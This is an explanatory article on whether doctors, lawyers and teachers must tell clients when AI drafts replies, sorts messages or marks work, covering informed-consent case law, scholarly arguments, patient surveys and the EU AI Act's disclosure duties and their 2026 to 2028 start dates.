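# Disclosure Duties When AI Replaces a Professional's Judgment

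## How AI takes over a professional's judgment without the client knowing

Disclosure of AI use means telling patients, clients and students that an AI system did some of the work they came to a professional for. The subject has developed around large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, because they can write a doctor's reply, a lawyer's letter or a teacher's comments in the tone people expect from the professional. People who receive such a text usually assume that someone with the right training thought about the matter first, and there is little in the text to show them when that assumption is wrong. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers 366 US studies. In several of them, participants could not reliably tell an AI's reply to a patient from a clinician's.

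Much of the evidence comes from patient portals, the websites and apps where patients read their records and write to their clinic. Olsen (2026), in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*, reported that patient-written messages rose 153 percent between 2020 and 2025, and clinics have turned to AI partly to keep up. Even before that, patients could be mistaken about who had answered them. At Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, patients address a message to one clinician, but other clinicians or office staff may open it and reply, according to *Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages*, which drew on messages from 2018 to 2023. Patients could still assume that someone at the clinic had read their question and written the answer, but with AI that may be false too.

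### Three cases

Three invented people show what is at stake.

A 71-year-old patient who has just started a blood-pressure drug asks through the patient portal whether it can cause dizziness. The general answer is that it does fairly often and that the dizziness tends to pass. That may be a poor answer for her, because her record shows a fall last winter and a second drug that also lowers blood pressure.

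A tenant wants his deposit back, and his landlord has offered half. The tenant's lawyer sends him a two-page letter advising him to take the offer because a court claim would probably fail.

A student gets an essay back with a mark of 58 and five margin comments, all under the teacher's name. A 60 would have qualified the student for the advanced course next year.

All three will act on somebody's conclusion. They went to a professional, or took a professional's class, because they cannot easily check that conclusion themselves.

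### The patient's message, handled three ways

In the simplest arrangement, the AI speaks to the patient directly. In May 2026 Reid Health (2026), a health system in Indiana, launched Emmie, an assistant that the health-records company Epic built into its patient portal. Patients can ask at any hour what a test result means or what the doctor said about their blood pressure, and Emmie answers from the record. PatientGPT, a similar tool at Hartford HealthCare, also flags potential medication interactions, according to the American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026). That is very close to answering the dizziness question.

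Suppose the patient types her question into an assistant like these. She probably knows that she is using software. At Reid, for example, patients have to turn the feature on in their settings. But she may think she has told the clinic about her dizziness and that her doctor will see the message. An Epic director said in TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* (2026) that the care team does not have access to the chat transcripts. PatientGPT produces a summary that patients can send to their clinicians, but the patient has to think of sending it. If she doesn't, no clinician has considered her question, even if the fall was in the record the assistant used to answer her.

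In mediated use, the AI's output reaches the client through a human professional. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) covers 75 staff at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. A language model drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80 percent that nobody answered. Staff could start with the draft, begin from scratch, or use the ordinary reply window, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. They started with the draft in 19.4 percent of the cases where they saw one.

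Those figures are old for this field, and AI use has since spread to other kinds of message. Memorial Hermann (2026), a Houston health system, reported in September that an Epic tool had helped its staff write more than 55,000 messages to patients. The tool drafts a plain-language note on a test result, which the clinician can edit before sending. Clinicians who started from a draft saved an average of nine seconds per note. This small saving suggests that many still work on the text, though an average can easily hide a minority who send drafts untouched.

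Under this arrangement the patient receives four friendly sentences over her doctor's name. Dizziness is common in the first weeks, she should stand up slowly, and she should call if she feels faint. She believes that her doctor read the question with her record open. Perhaps that happened: the doctor saw the draft, remembered the fall, checked the other drug and decided that the advice would do. Or the doctor pressed "send" between two appointments. The patient sees the same four sentences either way. (How often professionals catch the errors in such drafts is a question with its own evidence.)

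The tenant's letter is also mediated use if the lawyer asked a model whether to settle and passed on the answer. Mediated use includes AI output that isn't prose, too. Clinical decision support systems are software that gives clinicians a prediction, classification or recommendation about a patient's care. Such a system may show the doctor a risk score, and the doctor then puts the advice into words.

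A professional can also write every word and still leave the decisive step to software. At many practices, medical assistants or care coordinators read incoming messages first and route them to a physician. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* describes growing interest in AI tools that scan the messages and flag emergencies, particularly at practices short of staff to sort them. Guo and colleagues cite a live trial in which a program routed messages automatically, with shorter response times and less handling by staff. Some sorting happens before the patient reaches a clinician. The booking portal described in the American Medical Association's *Intuitive AI portal “drives” patients where they need to go* analyses reported symptoms, looks for high-risk conditions and recommends a phone visit, a video visit or a written message.

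A patient sends in a question, and a program labels it a routine medication query and places it below forty others. Three days later a nurse opens it, writes a careful reply without any AI, and signs it. By then the patient has taken the wait to mean that somebody looked at the question and decided it wasn't urgent, though no person had seen it before the nurse did.

The same applies to the student's mark if a grading program produced the 58 and the teacher entered it under her own name. If a model also wrote the comments in the margin, those are mediated use, so a single essay can involve both arrangements.

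### Four statements that could correct the mistake

"Disclosure" is a loose word for at least four different statements, and they correct different mistakes.

| Statement | What it is | Where it fits | What the patient might read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity notice | A statement that the thing a person is talking to is an AI and not a human | The AI speaks to the person directly | "You are chatting with an AI system, not with a member of your care team." |
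| Use notice | A statement by a professional or organisation that AI helped produce its advice, message or work | Mediated use | "An AI tool drafted this reply. I read it and changed it before sending." |
| Decision notice | A statement that an AI system made, or helped to make, a decision about a person | The AI sorts, grades or decides out of sight | "Software ranked your message as routine. A nurse first read it on Thursday." |
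| Limits statement | What an assistant says about what it has not seen, cannot do or is not accountable for | Mainly where the AI speaks to the person directly | "I cannot examine you, and your doctor will not see this chat." |

The statements are not interchangeable. An identity notice on the doctor's reply would be false, because a human sent it. A use notice on the nurse's reply would also be false, because she wrote it alone, and the patient would still not know why it took three days. An identity notice would be accurate for the patient who chats with a portal assistant, but it would not help her, because she already knows it is an AI. She needs the limits statement because she is mistaken about whether the doctor will see the chat.

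When a professional uses AI to draft advice, the model may attach a warning, for instance that it had no list of the patient's other drugs or that it did not check whether the tenancy law had changed. The patient or tenant learns of the warning only if the professional passes it on, and a professional tidying up the draft is quite likely to delete it.

### Assistance and replacement

Much AI use only assists professionals. The AI corrects spelling, transcribes speech or finds a document, and the professional reaches the conclusion. AI replaces a professional's judgment when it reaches the conclusion and nobody reconsiders it. For example, a tenant's lawyer uses AI as an assistant when she runs a grammar checker over a letter she has thought through, but she lets it replace her judgment when she asks a model whether the tenant should settle and pastes in the reply. These two cases are easy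 to tell apart, but much current use falls between them.

Ambient AI systems draft the clinical note of a consultation, and *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* describes them as an increasingly regular part of clinical work. A note is far shorter than the conversation, so whoever writes it has to choose what to include. If a patient mentions that she gets dizzy only on standing up, and the draft leaves out "only on standing up", the next doctor will read a different complaint. A clinic may have bought the tool to transcribe consultations, but the tool now also selects what goes into the draft.

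Search has shifted in a similar way, from listing sources to giving answers. A doctor who once had to work out the answer from a list of articles can now get a summary that opens with "dizziness is common with this drug and usually harmless", and a doctor in a hurry may read no further. Similarly, a lawyer who searches for cases on deposits can get back a paragraph on the tenant's chances.

Even helping a patient write a question involves some judgment. Vanderbilt Health has introduced a portal assistant that asks patients a few follow-up questions, such as about a new symptom or a medication, and helps them write a clearer message. The care team still answers the message, but the assistant chooses the follow-up questions, which is part of what a nurse does on the telephone. If the assistant never asks about falls, the nurse who reads the message may not think to ask either.

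The main difficulty in telling assistance from replacement is that the difference depends on what the professional did after the AI produced its output, which the finished text doesn't show. If a doctor works through a patient's question about dizziness and agrees with the AI's draft reply, the AI has assisted her, but if she sends the same draft unread, it has replaced her judgment. Edits are weak evidence either way, because she may have rewritten the greeting and ignored the medical advice, or checked everything and found nothing to change.

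Time pressure may also push professionals from reviewing AI drafts toward letting the drafts replace their judgment. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that compared AI drafts with real replies and analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. It reports that physicians may spend more time editing the drafts than they would spend writing replies themselves. "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one," says Sarah Preum, one of the researchers. If editing generally takes longer, clinicians who properly reconsider each draft lose the time the clinic hoped to save, and some of those who do save time will be reconsidering very little.

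### How many doctors and teachers use AI for this work

Lawyers also report using AI, but for doctors and teachers, surveys from 2026 break that use down by task. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* questioned 1,692 US physicians in January and February. Of those who answered the question on tasks, 19 percent use AI to draft replies to portal messages, up from 9 percent in 2024. Seventeen percent use it for help with diagnosis, and 30 percent use it to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. The report's headline figure is that 81 percent of physicians use AI or are aware of it in their practice. That includes 9 percent who are unsure what their practice offers, while 72 percent use it for at least one purpose.

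The survey relies on physicians' own reports of which tasks they use AI for, so it cannot show how often anyone reconsidered the result. The physicians also ranked seven regulatory measures by how much each would raise their trust in AI and their willingness to adopt it. New requirements to tell patients about AI use ranked last on average. Because the question was about adoption, the ranking doesn't show what the physicians think patients ought to know.

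Many teachers use AI, but few use it for marking. In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), 62 percent of 545 US schoolteachers had used AI for their work. Of those users, 15 percent (about 9 percent of all the teachers) had used it for grading or written feedback, while 41 percent (about a quarter of all the teachers) had used it to communicate with parents or write reports. *From novelty to normal* (Wespieser, 2026) gives a higher figure for the United Kingdom, where 39 percent of teachers used AI for school reports in autumn 2025. A school report is a teacher's judgment of a child, so families probably encounter this problem more often in reports than in marked essays.

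In a Gallup survey of 2,069 US public-school teachers, 58 percent said they get no guidance, formal or informal, on using AI for grading and feedback (Ash and Senseman, 2026, *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*).

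## Whether the professional owes the client disclosure

Most writing on whether professionals owe their clients a use notice is about doctors, because medicine already has the doctrine of informed consent. Under that doctrine, a patient's agreement to a treatment counts only if the doctor first gave her the information she needed to decide. If AI use is part of that information, the doctor has to mention it. Other arguments for disclosure, based on honesty and on what the client paid for, apply more easily to the tenant and the student, who are not consenting to a treatment.

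### Informed consent and materiality

Under the legal test for disclosure, a doctor must tell a patient facts that are material to the patient's decision. The best-known American statement of the test comes from *Canterbury v. Spence*, which a federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1972. A surgeon had operated on a young man for back pain without telling him that the surgery carried a risk of paralysis. The court held that a risk is material when a reasonable person in the patient's position "would be likely to attach significance" to it in deciding whether to go ahead.

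Under this standard, a surgeon cannot justify withholding a fact by showing that other surgeons withhold it. But a fact is not material just because the patient cares about it, if a reasonable person in her place would not.

The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in 2015 in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board*, where an obstetrician had not told a diabetic woman that her baby's shoulders might get stuck during birth. Its test also covers a risk that the doctor knows, or should know, would matter to this particular patient. By analogy, a patient who has told her doctor that she distrusts AI would have a stronger claim to be told about its use than one who has never raised the subject.

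American law is less uniform. According to Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, the states divide about evenly between the reasonable-patient standard and an older one that asks what a reasonable physician would disclose. The physician standard is hard to apply to a new technology because physicians have not yet settled on a custom for disclosing it. Some states also require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures, which would exclude the question about dizziness.

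Even where the reasonable-patient standard applies, it does not obviously require disclosure of AI use. *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment* discusses fertility clinics that use AI to help choose embryos. Patients who start treatment have already agreed to have someone choose, but that makes the AI's role immaterial only if they care that the choice gets made and not who or what makes it. The same condition applies to the tenant, who agreed to receive legal advice and received it.

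### An input or a substitute

Cohen, a Harvard law professor, imagines a patient with prostate cancer whose doctor recommends surgery over active surveillance. The doctor explains the operation and its side effects at length, but doesn't mention that an AI system recommended it after analysing the patient's age, tumour size and health record. Cohen asks whether the patient has given informed consent.

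Cohen thinks that whether a doctor must disclose her use of AI depends on what the AI resembles. A doctor's recommendation already draws on half-remembered lectures, habits from training, journal articles and the results of recent patients. The law does not expect her to recite all of that, and most patients would find it odd if she did. If the AI is one more input of this kind, she has no duty to mention it.

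Courts have required doctors to tell patients when someone else will perform their surgery. In *Perna v. Pirozzi*, a New Jersey case from 1983, a patient agreed to have Dr. Pirozzi remove his kidney stones, but two other members of the group practice operated while Pirozzi was off duty. The state's Supreme Court held that a patient has a right to know who will operate. In *Hurley v. Kirk* (2017), the Oklahoma Supreme Court required a doctor to get consent before letting a non-doctor perform significant portions of an operation. An AI that supplies the recommendation might count as a substitute too. Cohen finds that comparison stronger the more automatically the doctor adopts its recommendations.

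Even so, Cohen concludes that in most cases a doctor who doesn't disclose the use of AI would not breach existing US informed consent law. The substitution cases concern surgery, where patients expect a particular person to do the work, and courts have seldom applied informed consent to diagnosis. A claim is more plausible if the AI had an outsized role in the decision, the hospital adopted it to save money, or the doctor falsely denied using it when the patient asked.

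Cohen also argues that whether the law should require disclosure depends mostly on the doctor's reasons for trusting the system. A doctor who chose a drug by consulting a Magic 8-Ball would plainly have to tell the patient, but one who prescribes aspirin without knowing how it works need not, because she has good evidence that it does. An AI system whose reasoning nobody can follow could resemble either case, depending on whether trials or a regulator's review support it. Cohen sees the strongest case for disclosure where the doctor has no such evidence, or where hospital policy or an insurer's payment rules limit her freedom to disregard the system.

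This analysis predates the tools that draft replies to patients and doesn't quite fit them, because the patient who asks about dizziness undergoes no procedure and signs no consent form. Yet a drafted reply comes closer than a risk score to replacing the doctor's judgment, because it is a finished answer in the doctor's voice. If the clinic never tested the drafting model on medication questions, her doctor also lacks the kind of evidence that excuses silence about aspirin.

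### Autonomy, reliance and fair dealing

The usual reason for requiring informed consent is autonomy, a person's ability to run her life by her own values. AI can interfere with autonomy when a system has values built in. The tenant's lawyer asks a model whether the tenant should settle, and its answer favours certain money now over a chance of the full deposit later. Many people would agree, but this tenant might prefer to fight, and a lawyer who just pastes in the answer hasn't asked him which he prefers.

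Clients also use the source of advice to decide how much to rely on it. When the tenant reads that a claim would probably fail, he assumes that his lawyer has read the lease and knows the local court. If he knew that a model had written the sentence, he might ask whether she had read the lease. Typical patients cannot evaluate a complex system, so Cohen doubts that disclosure helps them protect their medical interests. But the 71-year-old can ask, "Did you see that I fell last winter?" without any technical knowledge.

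The argument from fair dealing applies even when the advice is good. In *Perna*, the claim against Pirozzi was based on his agreement to operate and his duty of loyalty to the patient, however skilled the surgeons who replaced him were. A tenant who paid for a lawyer's judgment and got a model's has not received what he paid for, even if the letter is right. The argument is weaker for the student, since nobody paid for the marking of one essay. Still, the teacher put her name to a mark of 58 that kept the student out of a course, and the student took it to be her assessment.

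How much this argument supports depends on what clients expect. If everyone came to assume that lawyers' letters start as AI drafts, an undisclosed draft would mislead nobody. Cohen notes a circularity here, because whether AI use matters to patients depends partly on how common they think it is, and that depends on whether anyone has to tell them.

Most clients don't know to ask whether AI was used. *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* makes this point when it discusses truthfulness as a reason to disclose AI use even when it is not legally material. A patient with a real aversion to AI may never raise the subject because it does not occur to her that AI is involved. A rule of answering honestly when asked would therefore protect mainly the patients who already suspect AI use.

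### Hatherley's case against a general duty

The fullest argument against a duty to disclose is philosopher Joshua Hatherley's *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2024). Hatherley grants that disclosure might sometimes be prudent or admirable, but argues against the claim that a clinician who says nothing does something wrong, and rejects four arguments for the duty. The paper covers only clinical decision support.

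One argument for disclosure is that AI exposes patients to risk. Hackers might feed a system manipulated data, and the system might perform badly in a new hospital or be biased against some groups. Hatherley thinks the hacking danger is exaggerated, since such attacks are easy to detect and would mostly be used for insurance fraud. If a system is unreliable, Hatherley argues, the hospital should restrict it or stop using it rather than shift responsibility onto patients by asking them to accept the risk. Hatherley adds that doctors have biases too, which nobody makes them disclose.

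Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm offer another argument, that patients may refuse diagnosis or treatment planning that involves AI because they have a right to act on rational concerns about its future effects on society. Patients cannot use that right if they don't know AI is involved. Hatherley replies that such a broad right would let patients refuse anything they have rational concerns about, including the cost controls of managed care. It would also become unworkable once AI is built into X-ray and MRI machines, because hospitals would have to keep a second set of equipment without AI.

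Hatherley argues against materiality by repeating Cohen's point about inputs and adding three more. First, what patients care about cannot settle what doctors owe them. Many patients in a homophobic society might refuse a gay doctor, but he would not be obliged to come out. Second, evidence that people avoid algorithms does not show that they avoid doctors who use them. Third, avoiding an algorithm that outperforms humans is irrational, so a "reasonable" patient would not do it.

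Some of these arguments are weaker than they look. Whether people think less of professionals who use AI is an empirical question, and experiments on the trust penalty now test it directly. The point about irrationality assumes that the AI's judgment is better, but a patient is sensible to be wary of a draft that may have left out her fall.

Hatherley last argues against the autonomy argument, which has two versions. The first concerns values built into the AI, as when a cancer system puts length of life ahead of its quality. Hatherley answers that textbooks contain values too, and that a doctor who knows which values are built in can still discuss the options with the patient. The second version is that doctors cannot explain an opaque system's conclusions. Hatherley replies that disclosure would not help, because the doctor could still say only that the conclusion came from the AI.

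Hatherley also worries that disclosure could do harm. A hospital could use a notice to avoid blame for a bad system or careless use, claiming that it had done its duty by the patient. This is a serious objection to treating notice as a substitute for safety, but it doesn't show that a hospital may skip the notice. Surgeons still need a patient's consent, even though a consent form doesn't excuse bad surgery.

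Hatherley's doctoral thesis, *Data over dialogue* (2025), argues for the opposite conclusion. It defends a duty to disclose AI used for treatment recommendations, relying on autonomy, safety, privacy and the same right to refuse that the paper rejects.

Hatherley's case against a general duty to disclose depends on the assumption that the system "only provides information for clinicians to consider". The case is strong where that is true, but the assumption is false when a doctor sends the AI's draft unread. Hatherley would presumably say that the wrong is then the careless use, not the failure to disclose it. However, the doctor can commit both wrongs, and not telling the patient helps hide the carelessness from the person with the most reason to look for it.

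A duty to disclose would mostly affect conscientious people, since a doctor who doesn't read her AI-written drafts is unlikely to announce it. The duty may still be worth having, because a doctor who must write "I checked this against your record" has a reason to check.

### Sutures, reference books and finished answers

Professionals often compare AI to tools that nobody discloses. For *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulizio, Dua and colleagues (2026) held three focus groups with 19 people at the Texas Medical Center in Houston. One participant, a bioinformatician, asked whether surgeons need permission to use a particular type of suture, and whether a doctor on call at night should confess to looking something up.

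The suture example conflates telling the patient with asking her permission. A surgeon who needed permission might have to use a suture he thought wrong, but one who only had to tell her would still control the choice. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* makes a similar distinction. It finds that patients have no unrestricted right to decide which aids a clinician may think with, but holds that clinicians should explain whether a language model is involved, what it does and how far a human reviews the result. So even if Hatherley is right that patients have no veto over AI, clinicians could still have a duty to tell them about its use.

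Comparing AI to a suture or a reference book supports nondisclosure only for some uses. A suture carries out the surgeon's decision. A reference book contains a general statement, such as that a drug often causes dizziness, and the doctor still has to work out what it means for a woman who fell last winter. A model that drafts the reply both supplies the general statement and applies it to the patient. If the doctor then works out for herself how the statement applies, the draft has served much like a reference book. If she doesn't, nobody with medical training has applied it to this patient.

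Cohen offers a closer comparison. A young doctor, stuck on a diagnosis, telephones a senior mentor, who gives an entirely different one. The young doctor cannot see why but trusts the mentor, and gives the patient the new diagnosis without mentioning the call. Cohen is unsure whether this wrongs the patient, and it is hard to say. The mentor's track record counts in favour of silence. But the mentor is also a doctor, so the patient is still right to think that a doctor worked out her diagnosis, whereas she would be wrong if an AI had taken the mentor's place.

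### Harm, and what the patient can do

If a doctor does owe the patient disclosure, saying only that AI helped may not be enough. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby has doubted that such notice means much to patients. Cohen is scornful of a form that mentions "a large number of inputs" including machine learning, which would satisfy a formality without informing the patient. Long explanations, however, make it harder for patients to pick out the risks that matter.

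Michelle Mello and colleagues, writing in *JAMA* in 2025, propose deciding whether to tell patients about AI based on the risk of harm and what the patient can do with the information. A patient can do little with the knowledge that an ECG machine contains AI software, since she can hardly ask for a different machine. An AI-drafted reminder of the clinic's opening hours can do her little harm.

The dizziness question ranks high on both counts. The standard reassurance is harmless for most people, but her fall and her second drug make it risky for her. She can also act on a notice easily, by writing back about the fall, calling a pharmacist, or asking whether her doctor looked at the other prescription. To do any of this, she needs to know what the doctor did as well as what the AI did. She would know to call if the doctor wrote "I have not checked your other medicines," but she could not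 tell from "An AI tool drafted this reply" whether the doctor had checked them.

If a clinic applies the test patient by patient, nobody will flag a message as risky when the draft doesn't account for the patient's history and the doctor doesn't check it. The clinic would do better to decide by type of message, and give notice on all medication advice.

The same two considerations favour telling the tenant, because he could lose half his deposit and could ask for a proper review before accepting. They also favour telling the student, if the school lets students ask a teacher to reread the essay.

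### What people say they want

Phelps, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools*, surveyed 313 patients of a San Francisco health system that serves many poor people. Ninety-two percent wanted to be notified when clinicians use AI tools in their care. Only 5 percent of those invited responded, however, and although Phelps and colleagues weighted the answers, people with strong views may well have been more likely to reply. Respondents also didn't have to give anything up to say yes to more information.

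Interviews show more disagreement. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 patients and 11 physicians in Belgium about a planned tool for reading scans. One patient compared his physician to a plumber, whose tools he would never ask about: "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." Another wanted to be told so that he would know AI had also influenced the physician's opinion. Some patients wanted the information to decide whether to trust the result at all.

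The physicians also disagreed. Some saw disclosure as part of respecting the patient's autonomy, while a radiologist feared it would muddle a clear report. Several worried that a system tuned to miss nothing would produce false alarms, and that patients who saw them would become anxious or seek needless treatment.

For *Attitudes of people living with dementia and their carers*, Linder, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people with dementia and 14 carers in Britain about AI in medication reviews, where a clinician goes through everything a patient takes. The woman with dizziness needs something similar. One carer said they would trust a doctor who took the time to explain what the computer showed. Others saw no need to be told that AI was used, because they trusted the National Health Service to have tested any tool it approved.

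Views in the Houston groups divided roughly by role. Patient advocates and ethicists favoured notifying patients, especially about AI use in diagnosis, treatment plans and portal messages, though only two advocates and one ethicist took part. Physicians feared overwhelming patients, and one provider expected to spend most of each visit explaining AI. Some participants told Ulizio and colleagues that they would inform patients without offering an opt-out. Another physician did not see how to switch off some of the models, and wondered whether a patient who objected would have to go without care.

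These studies are small, and many participants had never knowingly encountered the tools they were judging. In the survey that accompanied the Belgian interviews, 12 of 51 patients were not sure whether AI had been used in their own diagnosis. Still, the disagreement is narrower than it appears. The man who made the plumber comparison trusted his physician to use the tool. The Belgian patients consistently wanted a physician to remain responsible for the decision, and 82 percent of the San Francisco patients wanted clinicians to oversee the AI. Even patients who are indifferent to which tools their doctor uses may care a great deal if she has stopped judging for herself.

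Since patients differ, a clinic could ask each one whether she wants to hear how her doctor reached a recommendation, and explain the AI's part only to those who say yes. Cohen was sceptical of this idea because people cannot easily tell whether they want information before they know what it is. The woman with dizziness might well say no, since it would not occur to her that her doctor may never have read the question.

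## What European Union law requires

European Union law places no general duty on doctors, lawyers or teachers to tell clients that AI did part of their work. Member states can go further, as Italy did in 2025 with a law requiring professionals to give clients clear information about the AI systems they use. Two EU regulations impose narrower duties. The AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with some AI systems, and when some others are used to make or help make decisions about them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people rights when software alone decides something important about them. Which duties apply to a clinic, law firm or school depends on whether the client deals with the AI directly, whether the AI Act classes the system as high-risk, and whether the system makes decisions from personal data.

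The AI Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for non-private purposes. A clinic that buys a portal assistant is a deployer, but its doctors are not separate deployers when they use the tool under the clinic's instructions. A lawyer who practises alone is the deployer of any AI system she uses in her work.

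### Whether the client deals with the AI directly

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required providers to design their systems so that people who interact with an AI learn that it is one. The guidelines annexed to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, explain this requirement most fully. They are meant to help national regulators apply the Act, but they are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

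Under the guidelines, Article 50(1) applies only to systems that meet four conditions. The system must be an AI system, which excludes an out-of-office reply or a menu of fixed answers. Its provider must intend it to interact, which means information passes both ways, though one question and one reply are enough. The interaction must be direct, and it must be with natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies. A portal assistant that answers patients' questions meets all four conditions. A transcription tool doesn't, and neither does a program that only shows a doctor a risk score, because nobody converses with it.

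Article 50(1) binds only the provider. If a clinic buys a portal assistant, the vendor must build in the notice, and the clinic has no duty under this paragraph. A hospital that develops a chatbot and launches it under its own name is the provider, so it must build in the notice. An American vendor has the same duty if it puts its system on the EU market. Providers may choose the form of the notice, but a line in the terms and conditions is not enough.

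Providers of AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or managing correspondence, must ensure that an agent discloses whom it is acting for as well as that it is an AI. If a law firm's agent emailed the tenant to ask for his lease, it would have to tell him that it was an AI acting for the firm. Because providers often can't predict whether an agent will contact a person, the European Commission expects them to build agents that identify themselves wherever such contact is reasonably likely. An agent should also identify itself to the person instructing it at key steps, including when it relies on another agent's output.

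A provider can leave out the notice if the AI would be obvious to a person who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. The Commission reads this exception narrowly, requiring "almost no doubt left" and excluding systems open to the general public, which includes children and elderly people. Nearly every patient portal therefore falls outside the exception, even if most patients know they are using software.

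The Commission's examples of obvious AI include a system that only properly trained health professionals use, to support diagnosis and suggest treatments. The exception for obvious AI makes sense here because the doctor knows she is using AI. Her patient never interacts with the system, so the patient would not be entitled to an identity notice even without the exception.

### When a human passes on the AI's output

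For people who consult professionals, the biggest gap in Article 50(1) is the European Commission's exclusion of "indirect or mediated human interaction" from the disclosure duty. The Commission's examples are customer service staff who use AI tools to help them communicate, and AI output that reaches someone through another person rather than directly from the system. A doctor who sends an AI-drafted reply fits both descriptions.

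The Commission saw that a provider might try to avoid the notice by adding a human who could step in but never does. Under its guidelines, the "mere possibility" of human review does not remove the duty to give notice. If a service mixes AI responses with human ones, each AI response needs disclosure unless humans have "properly reviewed" it and sent it as the patient's main correspondents. This is a review exemption, a rule that removes the duty to disclose when a qualified human has reviewed the AI's output, although the guidelines do not mention qualifications.

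Suppose a portal sends an AI's replies automatically after ten minutes unless a nurse stops them. Even though the nurse could review every reply, the patient would still be dealing directly with the AI, so the provider would owe the patient an identity notice. The same should be true if a chatbot conducts the whole conversation while a nurse approves an occasional answer, because the nurse is not the patient's main correspondent.

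The guidelines are much weaker when a doctor sends a draft she has not read. Under the passage on mixed services, the patient should get a notice, because nobody properly reviewed the draft. But the vendor of the drafting tool could rely on the broader exclusion for output that another person passes on, which applies whether or not that person reviewed it. The guidelines on Article 50(1) also don't define proper review. The duty under Article 50(1) falls on the vendor, which usually can't tell whether the doctor read the draft, and not on the clinic, which could find out. A vendor could reduce the problem by, for instance, blocking the "send" button until the doctor has opened the patient's record, but the guidelines do not call for that.

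Two other paragraphs of Article 50 deal with text, but neither fills this gap. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. It exempts text that has gone through human review or editorial control, provided someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A clinic's web page about blood-pressure drugs might fall under this rule, but a private reply to one patient does not. Article 50(2) requires providers to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, but a patient cannot see these marks, and the Act does not require her doctor to mention them.

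### Whether the system is high-risk

An AI system is high-risk if its intended use is on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under the product-safety laws listed in Annex I.

Article 26(11) requires deployers of Annex III systems that "make decisions or assist in making decisions" about people to inform those people that they are subject to the system. The deployer owes this decision notice even if a human makes the final decision. The Act's preamble adds that the notice should give the system's purpose and the type of decisions it makes, and mention the right to an explanation.

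Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. If she asks, the deployer must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues that the explanations must be good enough for people to challenge the decision.

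The list of uses is in Annex III, as given in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In medicine, Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, and systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for ambulances or triage emergency patients. In education, it covers systems for admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person can access, and detecting cheating in tests. In the justice system, it covers tools that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case, and similar tools in alternative dispute resolution, but not the tools a lawyer uses to advise a client.

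Annex III also omits most clinical decision support. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is usually a medical device, and medical devices come under Annex I. A system that recommends surgery to a cancer patient's doctor, as in Cohen's prostate example, will therefore have to meet the Act's strict requirements on testing and human oversight, but Articles 26(11) and 86 will not require anyone to give the patient a notice or an explanation.

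Whether a use counts as high-risk depends on what the provider intended, as shown by its instructions and marketing. A program sold for marking essays plainly evaluates learning outcomes, but a general chatbot is harder to classify. Under Article 25, a school that marks work with a chatbot whose provider did not intend that use may itself become the provider of a high-risk system, with far heavier duties than giving a notice.

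A system on the list can also avoid being classified as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow preparatory task. The Act's preamble mentions a program that checks a teacher's finished marks for departures from her usual pattern. The European Commission released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation in May. It has until August 2027 to publish guidelines on classification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

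### How the 2026 omnibus changed the dates

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a regulation of 8 July that amends the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), as the regulation is called, attributes the delay to the slow preparation of technical standards and national authorities.

| Duty | Who owes it | Applies from |
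|---|---|---|
| Identity notice, Article 50(1) | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks, Article 50(2) | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Disclosure on published text, Article 50(4) | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Decision notice, Article 26(11) | Deployer of an Annex III system | 2 December 2027 |
| Explanation on request, Article 86 | Deployer of an Annex III system | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably 2 December 2027 in practice |

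The high-risk rules for Annex I products, including medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

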